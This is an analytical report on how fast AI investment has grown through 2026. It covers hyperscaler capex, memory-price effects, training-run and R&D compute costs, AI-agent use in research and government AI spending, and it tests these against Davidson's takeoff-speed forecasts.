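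The five-firm total excludes other AI investment. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Elon Musk's company xAI and four smaller data-centre owners, such as CoreWeave, spent $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Meta has moved two data-centre projects expected to cost $41 billion into joint ventures in which it owns 20%. It will rent the finished buildings, and its finance chief said the construction cost of the first venture would no longer appear in Meta's capex.

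### How much of the increase is higher prices

Some of the growth in spending reflects higher component prices rather than more hardware. In spring 2026, Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion and attributed $25 billion of that, or 13%, to rising prices for memory chips and other components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Meta also cited component prices when it raised its spending forecast by $10 billion.

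TrendForce revised its forecast in October for similar reasons. It raised expected spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds nearly $100 billion. It cited higher prices for servers, higher prices for components during the shortage, and suppliers asking for payment in advance. None of these means that the cloud companies will receive more machines than it previously expected.

TrendForce's estimate of the price effect is much larger than Microsoft's. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce calculated that memory would account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Contract prices for server DRAM, the working memory in servers, rose by 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise a further 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would raise prices to six times their mid-2025 level.

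The 68% is hard to believe, because memory cannot cost more than the machines that contain it. Alphabet spent 35% of its technical infrastructure budget on data centres in the third quarter of 2026, which left 65% for servers and networking equipment. Even the 47% would leave surprisingly little for AI processors.

But the 47% is useful for setting an upper limit on the price effect. If the figure is right and all this memory costs six times what it did in mid-2025, price rises would explain nearly 40% of the 2026 total. Without them, the five firms would be spending about $460 billion, and their spending would still have grown 27% a year since 2022, or 35% a year since 2024. If Microsoft's 13% is typical of all five firms, the rates are 36% and 53%. Higher memory prices therefore explain part of the surge, but spending would have risen a lot even without them.

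Server counts support the same conclusion. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow 32% in 2026 and nearly 36% in 2027. It expects their total value to rise by more than 90% in 2027, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, so the average price per server would rise by about 40%. Part of that increase pays for better machines, since the newest systems contain more powerful chips. Individual sellers can also differ from the average. Dell doubled its AI server revenue in a year more by selling additional units than through higher prices.

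Computing power has grown faster than the number of servers or the amount spent. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Computing power grows faster than spending because each generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI put the improvement at about 30% a year. If spending on chips grows 70% and each dollar buys 30% more computing power, the amount of computing power bought grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2, close to the observed 2.5.

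Chips take time to install, so the working stock is smaller than cumulative sales. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor introduced in 2022. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled during 2025. A November 2026 finding on its *Data Insights* page puts growth at 2.6 times over a year. Buyers were therefore still getting much more computing power each year, even though memory prices were rising steeply.

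### Comparison with the 2023 forecast

For the five firms between 2022 and 2026, the instantaneous growth rate is the natural logarithm (ln) of the total growth, divided by four years:

ln(755 ÷ 155) ÷ 4 = 1.58 ÷ 4 = 0.40, or 40% a year.

From 2024 to 2026 the growth rate is ln(755 ÷ 226) ÷ 2, or 60% a year. Using the October guidance would raise both rates slightly. If capex had grown at Davidson's 22% a year from 2022, it would have reached $374 billion in 2026, about half of what the companies are spending.

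The 22% was for chip production at unchanged prices, while capex also covers buildings and power equipment. As a prediction of AI budgets, it would have been badly wrong. The other available measures give very different rates.

| Measure | Period | Instantaneous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's forecast for chip production | after recognition | 22% (range 10–40%) |
| Five-firm capex | 2022–26 | 40% |
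| Five-firm capex | 2024–26 | 60% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | since 2024 | about 92% |
| AI server shipments | 2026 | 28% |
| AI server shipments (forecast) | 2027 | 31% |
| Supply of server memory, in bits (forecast) | 2027 | 24% |
| World chip revenue | 2026 | 65% |

Growth in the physical quantities of servers and memory is much closer to 22% than growth in the dollar figures is. The physical quantities are also an imperfect test, because manufacturers can make more server memory by making less memory for phones. Computing power is the least suitable comparison, since Davidson treated improvements in chips separately from growth in the number of chips.

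Revenue for the whole chip industry is the closest measure of what he had in mind, at least until prices jumped. It was about $550 billion when he made his estimates and $809 billion in 2025, according to Gartner (2026), a research firm. If his figure is for 2022, revenue grew only about 13% a year. Gartner expects it to rise 92% in 2026, to $1.6 trillion, including $837 billion from memory. Chip output doesn't nearly double in a year, so most of that jump must come from higher prices.

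AI spending was able to grow much faster than the chip industry because AI's share of chip revenue rose from less than 4%, on Davidson's figures, to 36.5% in 2026, on Gartner's. Gartner's definition is probably broader, including memory and other parts, but the rise is far too large to be explained by that difference.

AI's share of chip sales is 36.5%, so it can rise by a factor of only 2.7 before AI buys everything the industry makes. If AI purchases grew at 60% a year and total chip sales at 22%, AI would reach that limit in under four years. Chip production will therefore matter more to AI investment in the next few years than it has since 2022.

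Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI spending has held up much better so far. His path implies about $560 billion in 2026, close to the roughly $600 billion that makes up three-quarters of the five firms' likely spending of $795 billion. The $1 trillion a year that he expected around 2027 now looks likely too. His forecast then requires another eightfold increase over the following three years, which will be harder to achieve. Epoch AI puts current AI capex at almost 1% of gross world product, about a tenth of Davidson's ceiling.

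### Whether there was one moment of recognition

Total capex fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the obvious candidate for a single moment of recognition like the one in Davidson's simulation. Each company's record shows a more gradual change.

| Capex in $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (latest forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
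| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |

The fall in 2023 came entirely from Amazon and Meta, and the other three companies spent more. Microsoft's 2023 fiscal year ended in June and Oracle's in May, so roughly half of each had passed before ChatGPT could have much effect on budgets.

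Orders for AI chips rose long before total capex did. Epoch AI's estimates by chip model show that Nvidia shipped about 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and about 466,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power in these shipments grew almost sixfold. Some buyers had clearly changed their plans within a year of ChatGPT's release. A company could buy more AI chips without a larger budget by spending less on warehouses or ordinary servers, so capex is a poor guide to the earliest stage of recognition.

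Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each raised capex by more than half in 2024. Oracle's spending fell that year, then tripled in 2025. China's four largest cloud companies are starting a new round of AI investment, and TrendForce expects their combined capex to grow by more than 80% in 2026.

Even individual companies did not recognise AI's value all at once. If they had fully understood it in 2023, they would not have needed to revise their spending plans so often since. TrendForce's *Hyperscalers Ramp Up Capex Amid AI Boom, Risks Lurk* (2025) reports that Alphabet planned capex of $75 billion for 2025 in February of that year, $85 billion in July and $91–93 billion in October. Alphabet has since raised its forecast for 2026 from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion. Microsoft said in summer 2025 that its spending growth would slow in the coming fiscal year, but three months later it said growth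 would speed up.

The 2025 revisions are better evidence for this than the 2026 ones, because memory prices rose so steeply in 2026 that a company could raise its budget without wanting more computing power. Shortages can also delay spending, so a company's capex in a given year may be less than it wanted to spend.

Most of the reasons executives gave were about existing customers. Microsoft's Hood pointed to accelerating demand and a growing backlog of orders in October 2025. Alphabet raised its budget because of strong demand for AI. Meta, which has no comparable cloud business, said its own need for compute had grown faster than it expected a quarter earlier. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said "making a significantly larger investment here is very likely to be profitable".

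A company can fill a backlog of orders without believing that AI will soon do a large part of the world's cognitive work. Fitzgerald, who tracks mentions of superintelligence, found none in Amazon's or Alphabet's October 2026 earnings calls, though executives may believe more than they tell shareholders. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said the company's cloud business could reach $1 trillion in revenue within five to ten years. Meta is spending on Muse, an AI agent that is expensive to run, because it expects efficiency gains to make the agent profitable later. Both companies are betting on what AI will be worth, which fits Davidson's idea of recognition better than Microsoft's response to its order book does.

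Wall Street does not expect the surge to continue for long. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's series is that hyperscaler capex will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Oracle has told investors that its capex will fall in fiscal 2029. If these forecasts are right, the surge is a single very large increase, and the years of further growth that Davidson expected after AI's value was recognised will not follow.

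However, analysts' forecasts have been too low throughout the boom. The financial data company FactSet (2026) noted in July that analysts had repeatedly raised their estimates and pushed back the expected peak in capex growth. In 2025, the research firm Dell'Oro expected worldwide data-centre spending to pass $1 trillion a year in 2029. It now expects that to happen in 2026, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026).

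## How fast can spending on training runs and software research rise?

The hyperscalers use most of the chips they buy to serve customers, select what people see on social media or run smaller models, and never for a record-breaking training run. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, so their spending on training appears in their operating costs instead of their capex.

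### How developers divide their budgets

A developer spends money on research and development (R&D) compute, inference for customers, staff and other costs. R&D compute covers the final training runs that produce released models and the work leading up to them, such as running small experiments, generating artificial training data and training unreleased models. Epoch AI has estimated how Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, divide their spending.

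| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), with other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other costs | counted under staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
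| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Chinese figures come from documents the two companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain, because Epoch AI pieced them together from press reports. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. Its gross margin was 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Training models cost $4.1 billion, according to the same reports.

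Later accounts support the estimate. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's two compute figures total $6.8 billion for the year, which leaves $2.4 billion for the final quarter. That amount is plausible for a company growing so fast.

Final training runs use a small part of R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs for models such as GPT-4.5.

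To price a run, Denain and Wu estimated how many chip-hours it needed:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. They assumed 15–35% for most training, and a rental price of $1.50–3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10^25 FLOP on the chips they assumed would cost about $22 million, but their full ranges give $12 million to $56 million. The percentages for final runs are also shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

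According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, while R&D had a larger share in 2024. Press reports put OpenAI's total compute bill for 2025 at about $16 billion, so R&D compute cost roughly $8 billion. The inference half is slightly too small for a fair comparison with Anthropic, because until 2026 OpenAI did not pay for the compute when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, whereas Anthropic does pay in similar arrangements (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*).

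### What the largest runs cost

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Checking whether this growth has continued is hard because developers publish so little. Epoch AI has only limited data on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025.

OpenAI's total budget is an indirect check. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that again goes to R&D, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute will have risen from $5 billion in 2024 to $8 billion in 2025 and $25 billion in 2026. If final runs still take a tenth of R&D compute, their combined cost will have risen from $500 million to $2.5 billion in two years, or about 2.2-fold a year. This is close to the old trend, but the growth is uneven: 60% in the first year, then a tripling in the second.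 The estimate is also uncertain because both shares may have changed.

The cost of Anthropic's training runs has probably grown faster than the 2.4-fold trend. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Training costs have therefore outpaced the trend unless final training takes a much smaller share of compute spending than it did in 2023.

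Some of the recent increase reflects higher prices. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen by around 30% in 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic blamed the fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, according to Sacra.

The trend has therefore probably held, and may have sped up in 2026. Davidson's forecast for the period after recognition, 97% or 2.6-fold a year, is hardly faster than the growth since 2016. He forecast that this growth could continue at a scale where a single run uses a noticeable part of the world's chips.

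Training runs have grown partly because they last longer, but they are close to the limit of useful length. Training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach nine months around 2027. After that, bigger runs will require more computing power at once.

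### Taking chips from other users

A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply if it rents chips from another company. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal greatly increased Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's chip supply.

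Suppose the world spends $500 billion a year on compute, the largest run uses 1% of it, or $5 billion, and no run can use more than 10%. The share has one order of magnitude of room. If it grows at Davidson's 75%, the room lasts for

ln(10) ÷ 0.75 = 2.30 ÷ 0.75 = 3.1 years.

After three years, the training run's share of world spending is about 9.5%. World spending, growing at 22%, has reached $967 billion, so the run costs $92 billion. The run's cost has risen 18-fold, while world spending has not quite doubled. Soon afterwards the share reaches its limit, and growth in the run's cost drops from 97% to 22%.

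The room for growth depends on how much of the world's compute the leading developers already use. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of their compute for the end of 2025, along with their shares of an assumed worldwide total of 12 million to 16 million running H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11–15% |
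| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6–8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38–51% |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are rougher because Epoch AI had to guess how their parent companies divide chips between AI research and other work. DeepMind's could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

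A single training run uses a far smaller share than these. OpenAI spent about half its compute budget on R&D, and if a tenth of that went to final runs, they used about 5% of its compute. OpenAI has 11–15% of the world's AI compute, so its final runs used 0.5–0.7% of the world total. The largest run could therefore grow 14- to 18-fold before reaching Davidson's limit of 10%. At 75% growth a year, this would take three and a half to four years.

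OpenAI would find it hard to use 10% of the world's compute for one training run. If its share of world compute stayed at 15%, the run would take two-thirds of its compute, leaving little for experiments or paying customers. OpenAI would therefore have to gain a larger share of the world's chips as well as use a larger share of its own chips for the run.

The leading companies' share of the world's AI compute is growing, but much more slowly than 75% a year. In a May 2026 example, Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share at 20% and assumed that their compute would quadruple each year while the world's tripled. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching about 80% within five years. Growth of a third a year is an instantaneous rate of only 29%, so the other 46 points of Davidson's 75% would have to come from companies moving chips from other work to their largest training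 run.

Developers can move chips between projects quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, experiments on models of that class lost 59% of their chips, and about 85% of those chips went to other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Moving chips away from customers reduces revenue, however, and between 2024 and 2025 inference's share of OpenAI's compute rose while R&D's fell. Using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI expected that giving training a larger share of compute could sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for only one or two more years.

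OpenAI and Anthropic probably have less room to increase their share of the world's AI computing power than they did at the end of 2025. Outside forecasts of their electrical capacity imply that their computing power will roughly quadruple in 2026, while the world's total has been growing 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If both rates hold, their combined share will rise from 18–24% to 28–38% by the end of 2026, and they would need every AI chip in the world sometime in 2029. Their growth will have to slow before then unless chip production speeds up.

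Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer gain share, keeping compute growing fourfold a year would require AI capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already greatly accelerating economic growth. Without that acceleration, compute would still grow, because even constant capex adds chips each year and newer chips do more per dollar.

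Anthropic's contracts also suggest slower growth. It has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that cost before the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, which is less than three times its current rate of spending. If its spending grew fourfold each year, Anthropic would use up the $451.6 billion in about two years. But it can sign more contracts, and *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

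### Whether early scaling prevents a later jump

Davidson argued that developers who scale up early leave less room for a sudden jump in spending later. Fast growth can last about six years if the largest training run is using a hundredth of its maximum share when AI's value is recognised, but only about three if developers have already raised it to a tenth. The largest run reaches the same share in both cases, but when developers scale up early, more of the increase happens gradually before then.

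This mattered to him because, as he wrote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, a faster transition gives people less time to respond to evidence that AI is dangerous. It also leaves less time for safety research on models that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

He also thought early scaling might not have this calming effect, because bigger runs produce more impressive models, which may convince investors and governments of AI's value sooner. Early scaling would then use up some of the room for rapid growth but also make that growth start earlier.

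Developers did scale up earlier than he guessed. If spending had grown smoothly from his $10 million run in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, a run in 2024 would have cost about $45 million. OpenAI's final runs that year cost about $500 million in total. Even if the largest accounted for only a fifth of that, it cost about twice as much as his path implies. The surge in capex that followed fits his counterargument, although the timing alone can't show that larger models caused it.

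The surge also created new room for growth, which weakens the original argument. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, but the world's total about tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by only a third. Early scaling limits a later jump much less if it persuades other people to buy more chips.

### Spending on software research

Davidson based his 25% figure for software research partly on counts of authors, but today's developers spend more on R&D compute than on staff. MiniMax spends about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai two and a half times as much. At Anthropic in 2025, R&D compute cost more than staff and all other non-compute expenses combined.

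Research budgets can therefore grow much faster than the supply of trained researchers. Excluding final training runs, OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $4.5 billion in 2024 and perhaps $7.2 billion in 2025. That is a rise of 60%, compared with the 28% a year that Davidson's rate implies. Under the same assumptions as before, spending would triple in 2026. Algorithms would not necessarily improve three times as fast, because experiments on larger models cost more, and researchers may learn no more from each one than they used to learn from a small one.

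Staff numbers are also growing quickly. Headcounts that Epoch AI collected from media reports imply growth of about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic, though market research firms count about twice as many people at OpenAI. These figures include salespeople and managers. They also overstate growth in the field as a whole, because companies can hire researchers from their rivals. When Meta offered enormous pay packages to leading researchers in 2025, part of the extra spending only raised the pay of people already working on AI.

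Copying may limit how much companies want to spend on experiments. A developer behind the frontier can learn from published work, train on a rival's outputs or be encouraged by knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that such a company should need fewer experiments and could put more of its R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs fits this idea, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's share is also close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to establish whether developers behind the frontier need fewer experiments.

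### Whether AI labour counts as research investment

OpenAI's researchers now use AI agents enough to add noticeably to the cost of research. These programs carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code and monitoring experiments. OpenAI values this use at API prices, the list prices that outside customers pay. The median researcher used almost none in February 2026 and about $150 a day in June, judging by a chart that the programmer Willison (2026) described. By mid-August the median was above $600 a day, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

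In November, a second *Research acceleration* report (OpenAI, 2026) put the median at $2,400 a day, which meant it had quadrupled within three months. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) found similarly rapid growth. Willison suspects that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, better models are directly increasing research spending by giving researchers more reason to use them.

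At $2,400 a day, 250 working days come to $600,000 a year, comparable to a well-paid researcher's salary. OpenAI's cost is lower, since list prices include a profit margin. But the median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users consume. In August, the top tenth alone accounted for at least $700 a day per researcher, averaged across the whole research organisation.

Monthly doubling can't last long. If 1,000 researchers each averaged $2,400 of use a day at list prices, the total would be $600 million a year. Five or six more doublings would raise that to $25 billion, about half of OpenAI's total compute budget for 2026.

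Research done by AI agents should count as research investment because of its purpose, even though it is technically inference. OpenAI runs the agents on chips it already pays for, so their cost belongs in its compute budget. Adding the value of their work at list prices would count the same chips twice.

How much research the agents add is harder to measure than what they cost. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation, which includes engineers and project managers. If a day of agent work were worth only a tenth of a person's day, the agents would have added 31% to the organisation's research labour, more than a year of growth at Davidson's 25% a year.

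The right fraction is unknown and probably varies widely between tasks. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By November, agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, but they failed at three-quarters of the difficult programming tasks involved in running models for users.

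More AI labour also increases demand for chips. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025, though the company's compute had also grown. OpenAI expects compute to limit research more as other bottlenecks ease. Agents that design and launch experiments would then compete for chips with the experiments, final training runs and paying customers.

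## What have governments paid for, and how much more could they spend?

Private companies have paid for nearly all the growth in AI spending so far. Davidson expected governments and their militaries to recognise AI's value too. The US government now talks as though it has, but public budgets have changed much less. At a September announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The Pentagon has since renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

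Published totals for government investment often combine amounts that aren't directly comparable: the government's own spending, subsidies and tax relief, shares and loan guarantees, and announced projects that private investors will pay for.

Stargate, the best-known announcement, is a private partnership, although President Trump presented it at the White House in January 2025. The partners, who include OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, set out to raise $100 billion, and eventually $500 billion, to build data centres for OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI infrastructure's all-out spending spree*, much of the investment the administration took credit for would probably have happened under any president. The clearest public money in Stargate comes from the Abu Dhabi government, which backs MGX.

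### What the US government spends itself

NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress, contains the official figure for federal spending on AI research. That figure covers programmes mainly about AI and the AI-related parts of other computing research.

| Fiscal year | Programmes mainly about AI | AI within other programmes | Total |
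|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | $2.24 billion | $1.67 billion | $3.91 billion |
| 2025 (estimated) | $2.36 billion | $1.83 billion | $4.19 billion |
| 2026 (requested) | $1.83 billion | $0.99 billion | $2.82 billion |

In 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are together spending $4.2 billion about every two days. US federal agencies' request for AI research in 2026 was a third lower than the 2025 estimate, although NITRD notes that agencies tend to spend more on this research than they request.

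Little of the money goes towards building more powerful AI. The largest funder in 2025 was the National Institutes of Health, a medical research agency, with $1.26 billion. More than three-quarters of that went to programmes mainly about something else, such as analysing large sets of medical data. The Pentagon, including its research agency DARPA, reported about $0.85 billion. These figures have no line for the intelligence agencies and leave out purchases of AI services, so total federal spending on AI is higher.

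The Pentagon asked for far more in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. It requested $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal, a project to build government-owned data centres and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop. WRTV's *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict* reports that it also wanted nearly $55 billion for a group that develops drones and AI-enabled weapons, and that the group had started with just $225 million. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes a further request that may overlap with AI Arsenal.

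Congress seems unlikely to provide all of this. The White House wanted $350 billion of its defence budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). The $4.2 billion request depends entirely on that route. Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

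The Senate's draft moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $47.2 billion for munitions, but only an additional $3 billion for the autonomous weapons group.

Even if Congress approved all three requests in full, the total would be under $90 billion, most of it for weapons. The five firms will probably spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

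### Subsidies, tax relief and shares

Public money matters more to chipmakers than to the companies that buy chips. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories and a 25% tax credit on eligible spending, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Spread over five years, the grants come to about $8 billion a year, which is 6% of Davidson's $130 billion figure for the chip industry's annual capex but only 1% of what the five firms are spending in 2026.

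Data-centre owners benefit more from general tax rules. Since 2025, US companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profit at once. At a 21% tax rate, a company that buys $100 of servers saves $21 in tax immediately. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the savings would be worth about $18 today at an 8% discount rate. The rule lowers the cost of the servers by about 3%, which is too little to explain the fivefold rise in spending since 2022.

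Shares and guarantees are harder to value, because the government may get its money back. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in return for $8.9 billion of support it had already awarded but not yet paid. Adding this stake to the original grants would count the same money twice.

A loan guarantee can support far more investment than it costs. If a government guarantees a $10 billion loan with a 5% chance of default, and the lender would lose half the money in a default, the guarantee's expected cost is $250 million. Counting the full $10 billion as public spending overstates that cost fortyfold, although the loan might not have been made without the guarantee.

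### China, the European Union and the Gulf

China relies more on state investment funds. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in capital from the finance ministry, state banks and other state bodies. The American think tank SCSP (2024) reported that China was also raising public research spending, subsidising computing power and giving companies data to train models. Local governments and state-owned companies invest as well, so the fund alone understates China's public spending.

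Private AI investment in China is still far below that in the United States. Chinese hyperscalers expect to invest $84 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, about a ninth of the $757 billion that Goldman Sachs forecast for American hyperscalers, according to *Wall Street expects US artificial intelligence spending to top $1 trillion* (Ramesh, 2026). If the chip fund invests its capital over five years, it would add about $9 billion a year.

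In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, about €150 billion of it from companies and private investors. The most specific part was a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend about €20 billion every ten days.

The Gulf states mostly act as investors. MGX has put money into Stargate and into a fund with Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock that aims to invest up to $100 billion, including borrowed money. Axios reports that the Abu Dhabi state fund ADQ and an American partner plan to invest more than $25 billion in power for data centres and other industrial users. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. These investors want influence as well as a financial return, and much of their money pays for data centres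 in the United States.

US federal research and chip grants, China's chip fund and the EU's gigafactory fund come to perhaps $26 billion a year, if each fund lasts five years. This total excludes the Gulf's investments, all tax relief and any spending that can't be put on an annual basis. World AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Even if the public total were three times as large, it would still be less than a tenth of private spending.

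### Why a state might spend more

A government that fears falling behind a rival may keep investing where a company would stop, and this fear already appears in American policy. A White House memo on research priorities warned that "American dominance is not guaranteed", as Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reports. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

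The comparison with the Manhattan Project has limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the atomic bomb and Moon programmes succeeded partly because each had one concrete goal, set in response to a perceived threat, and because the government was the customer for the result. The energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s had several conflicting goals and needed commercial buyers. Its funding fell steadily during the 1980s as oil became cheaper.

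AI resembles both cases. Its military uses give governments a reason to buy it even if it isn't commercially profitable, but most of its customers are private, and the goal of "acquiring AGI" is much vaguer than landing on the Moon. A specific threat, such as a rival's military breakthrough, would be more likely to cause a surge in public spending than a general wish to lead in AI.

### Raising investment without paying for it

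Governments can also increase private investment by removing obstacles. Electricity is the clearest example, because the delay in building power plants is a bigger obstacle than their price. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a single American cluster of chips equivalent to 27 million Nvidia H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The gas-fired plants to supply it might cost only $8 billion, but plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build.

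The US government could shorten that wait with the Defense Production Act, which lets it put priority orders ahead of other customers'. The Manhattan Project used a similar power to get scarce materials. Federal agencies can also approve permits faster or offer public land, although local voters can still block a data centre.

Procurement reduces a chipmaker's risk that demand will not last. If a government promises to buy some of a new fab's output for ten years, investing in the fab is less risky for the company, and the government pays nothing until the chips arrive.

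By licensing chip exports, the US government can allow billions of dollars of foreign investment to go ahead at almost no cost to itself. Gulf investors can't build large data centres at home without advanced chips, and the US government decides how many they may import. In November 2025 it allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

### How export controls reduce investment

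Export controls can reduce investment, because a chipmaker decides how much to invest based on its total expected sales. Suppose that a new chip costs $10 billion to develop and would earn $9 billion outside China and $3 billion in China. The company would make a $2 billion profit. If its government closed the Chinese market, the project would lose $1 billion and the company would cancel it. If the chip would earn $40 billion in other markets, the company would develop it even without sales in China.

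Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 to comply with earlier US limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for that chip too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Companies that have lost money this way have a reason to invest less in products for markets that a government may close.

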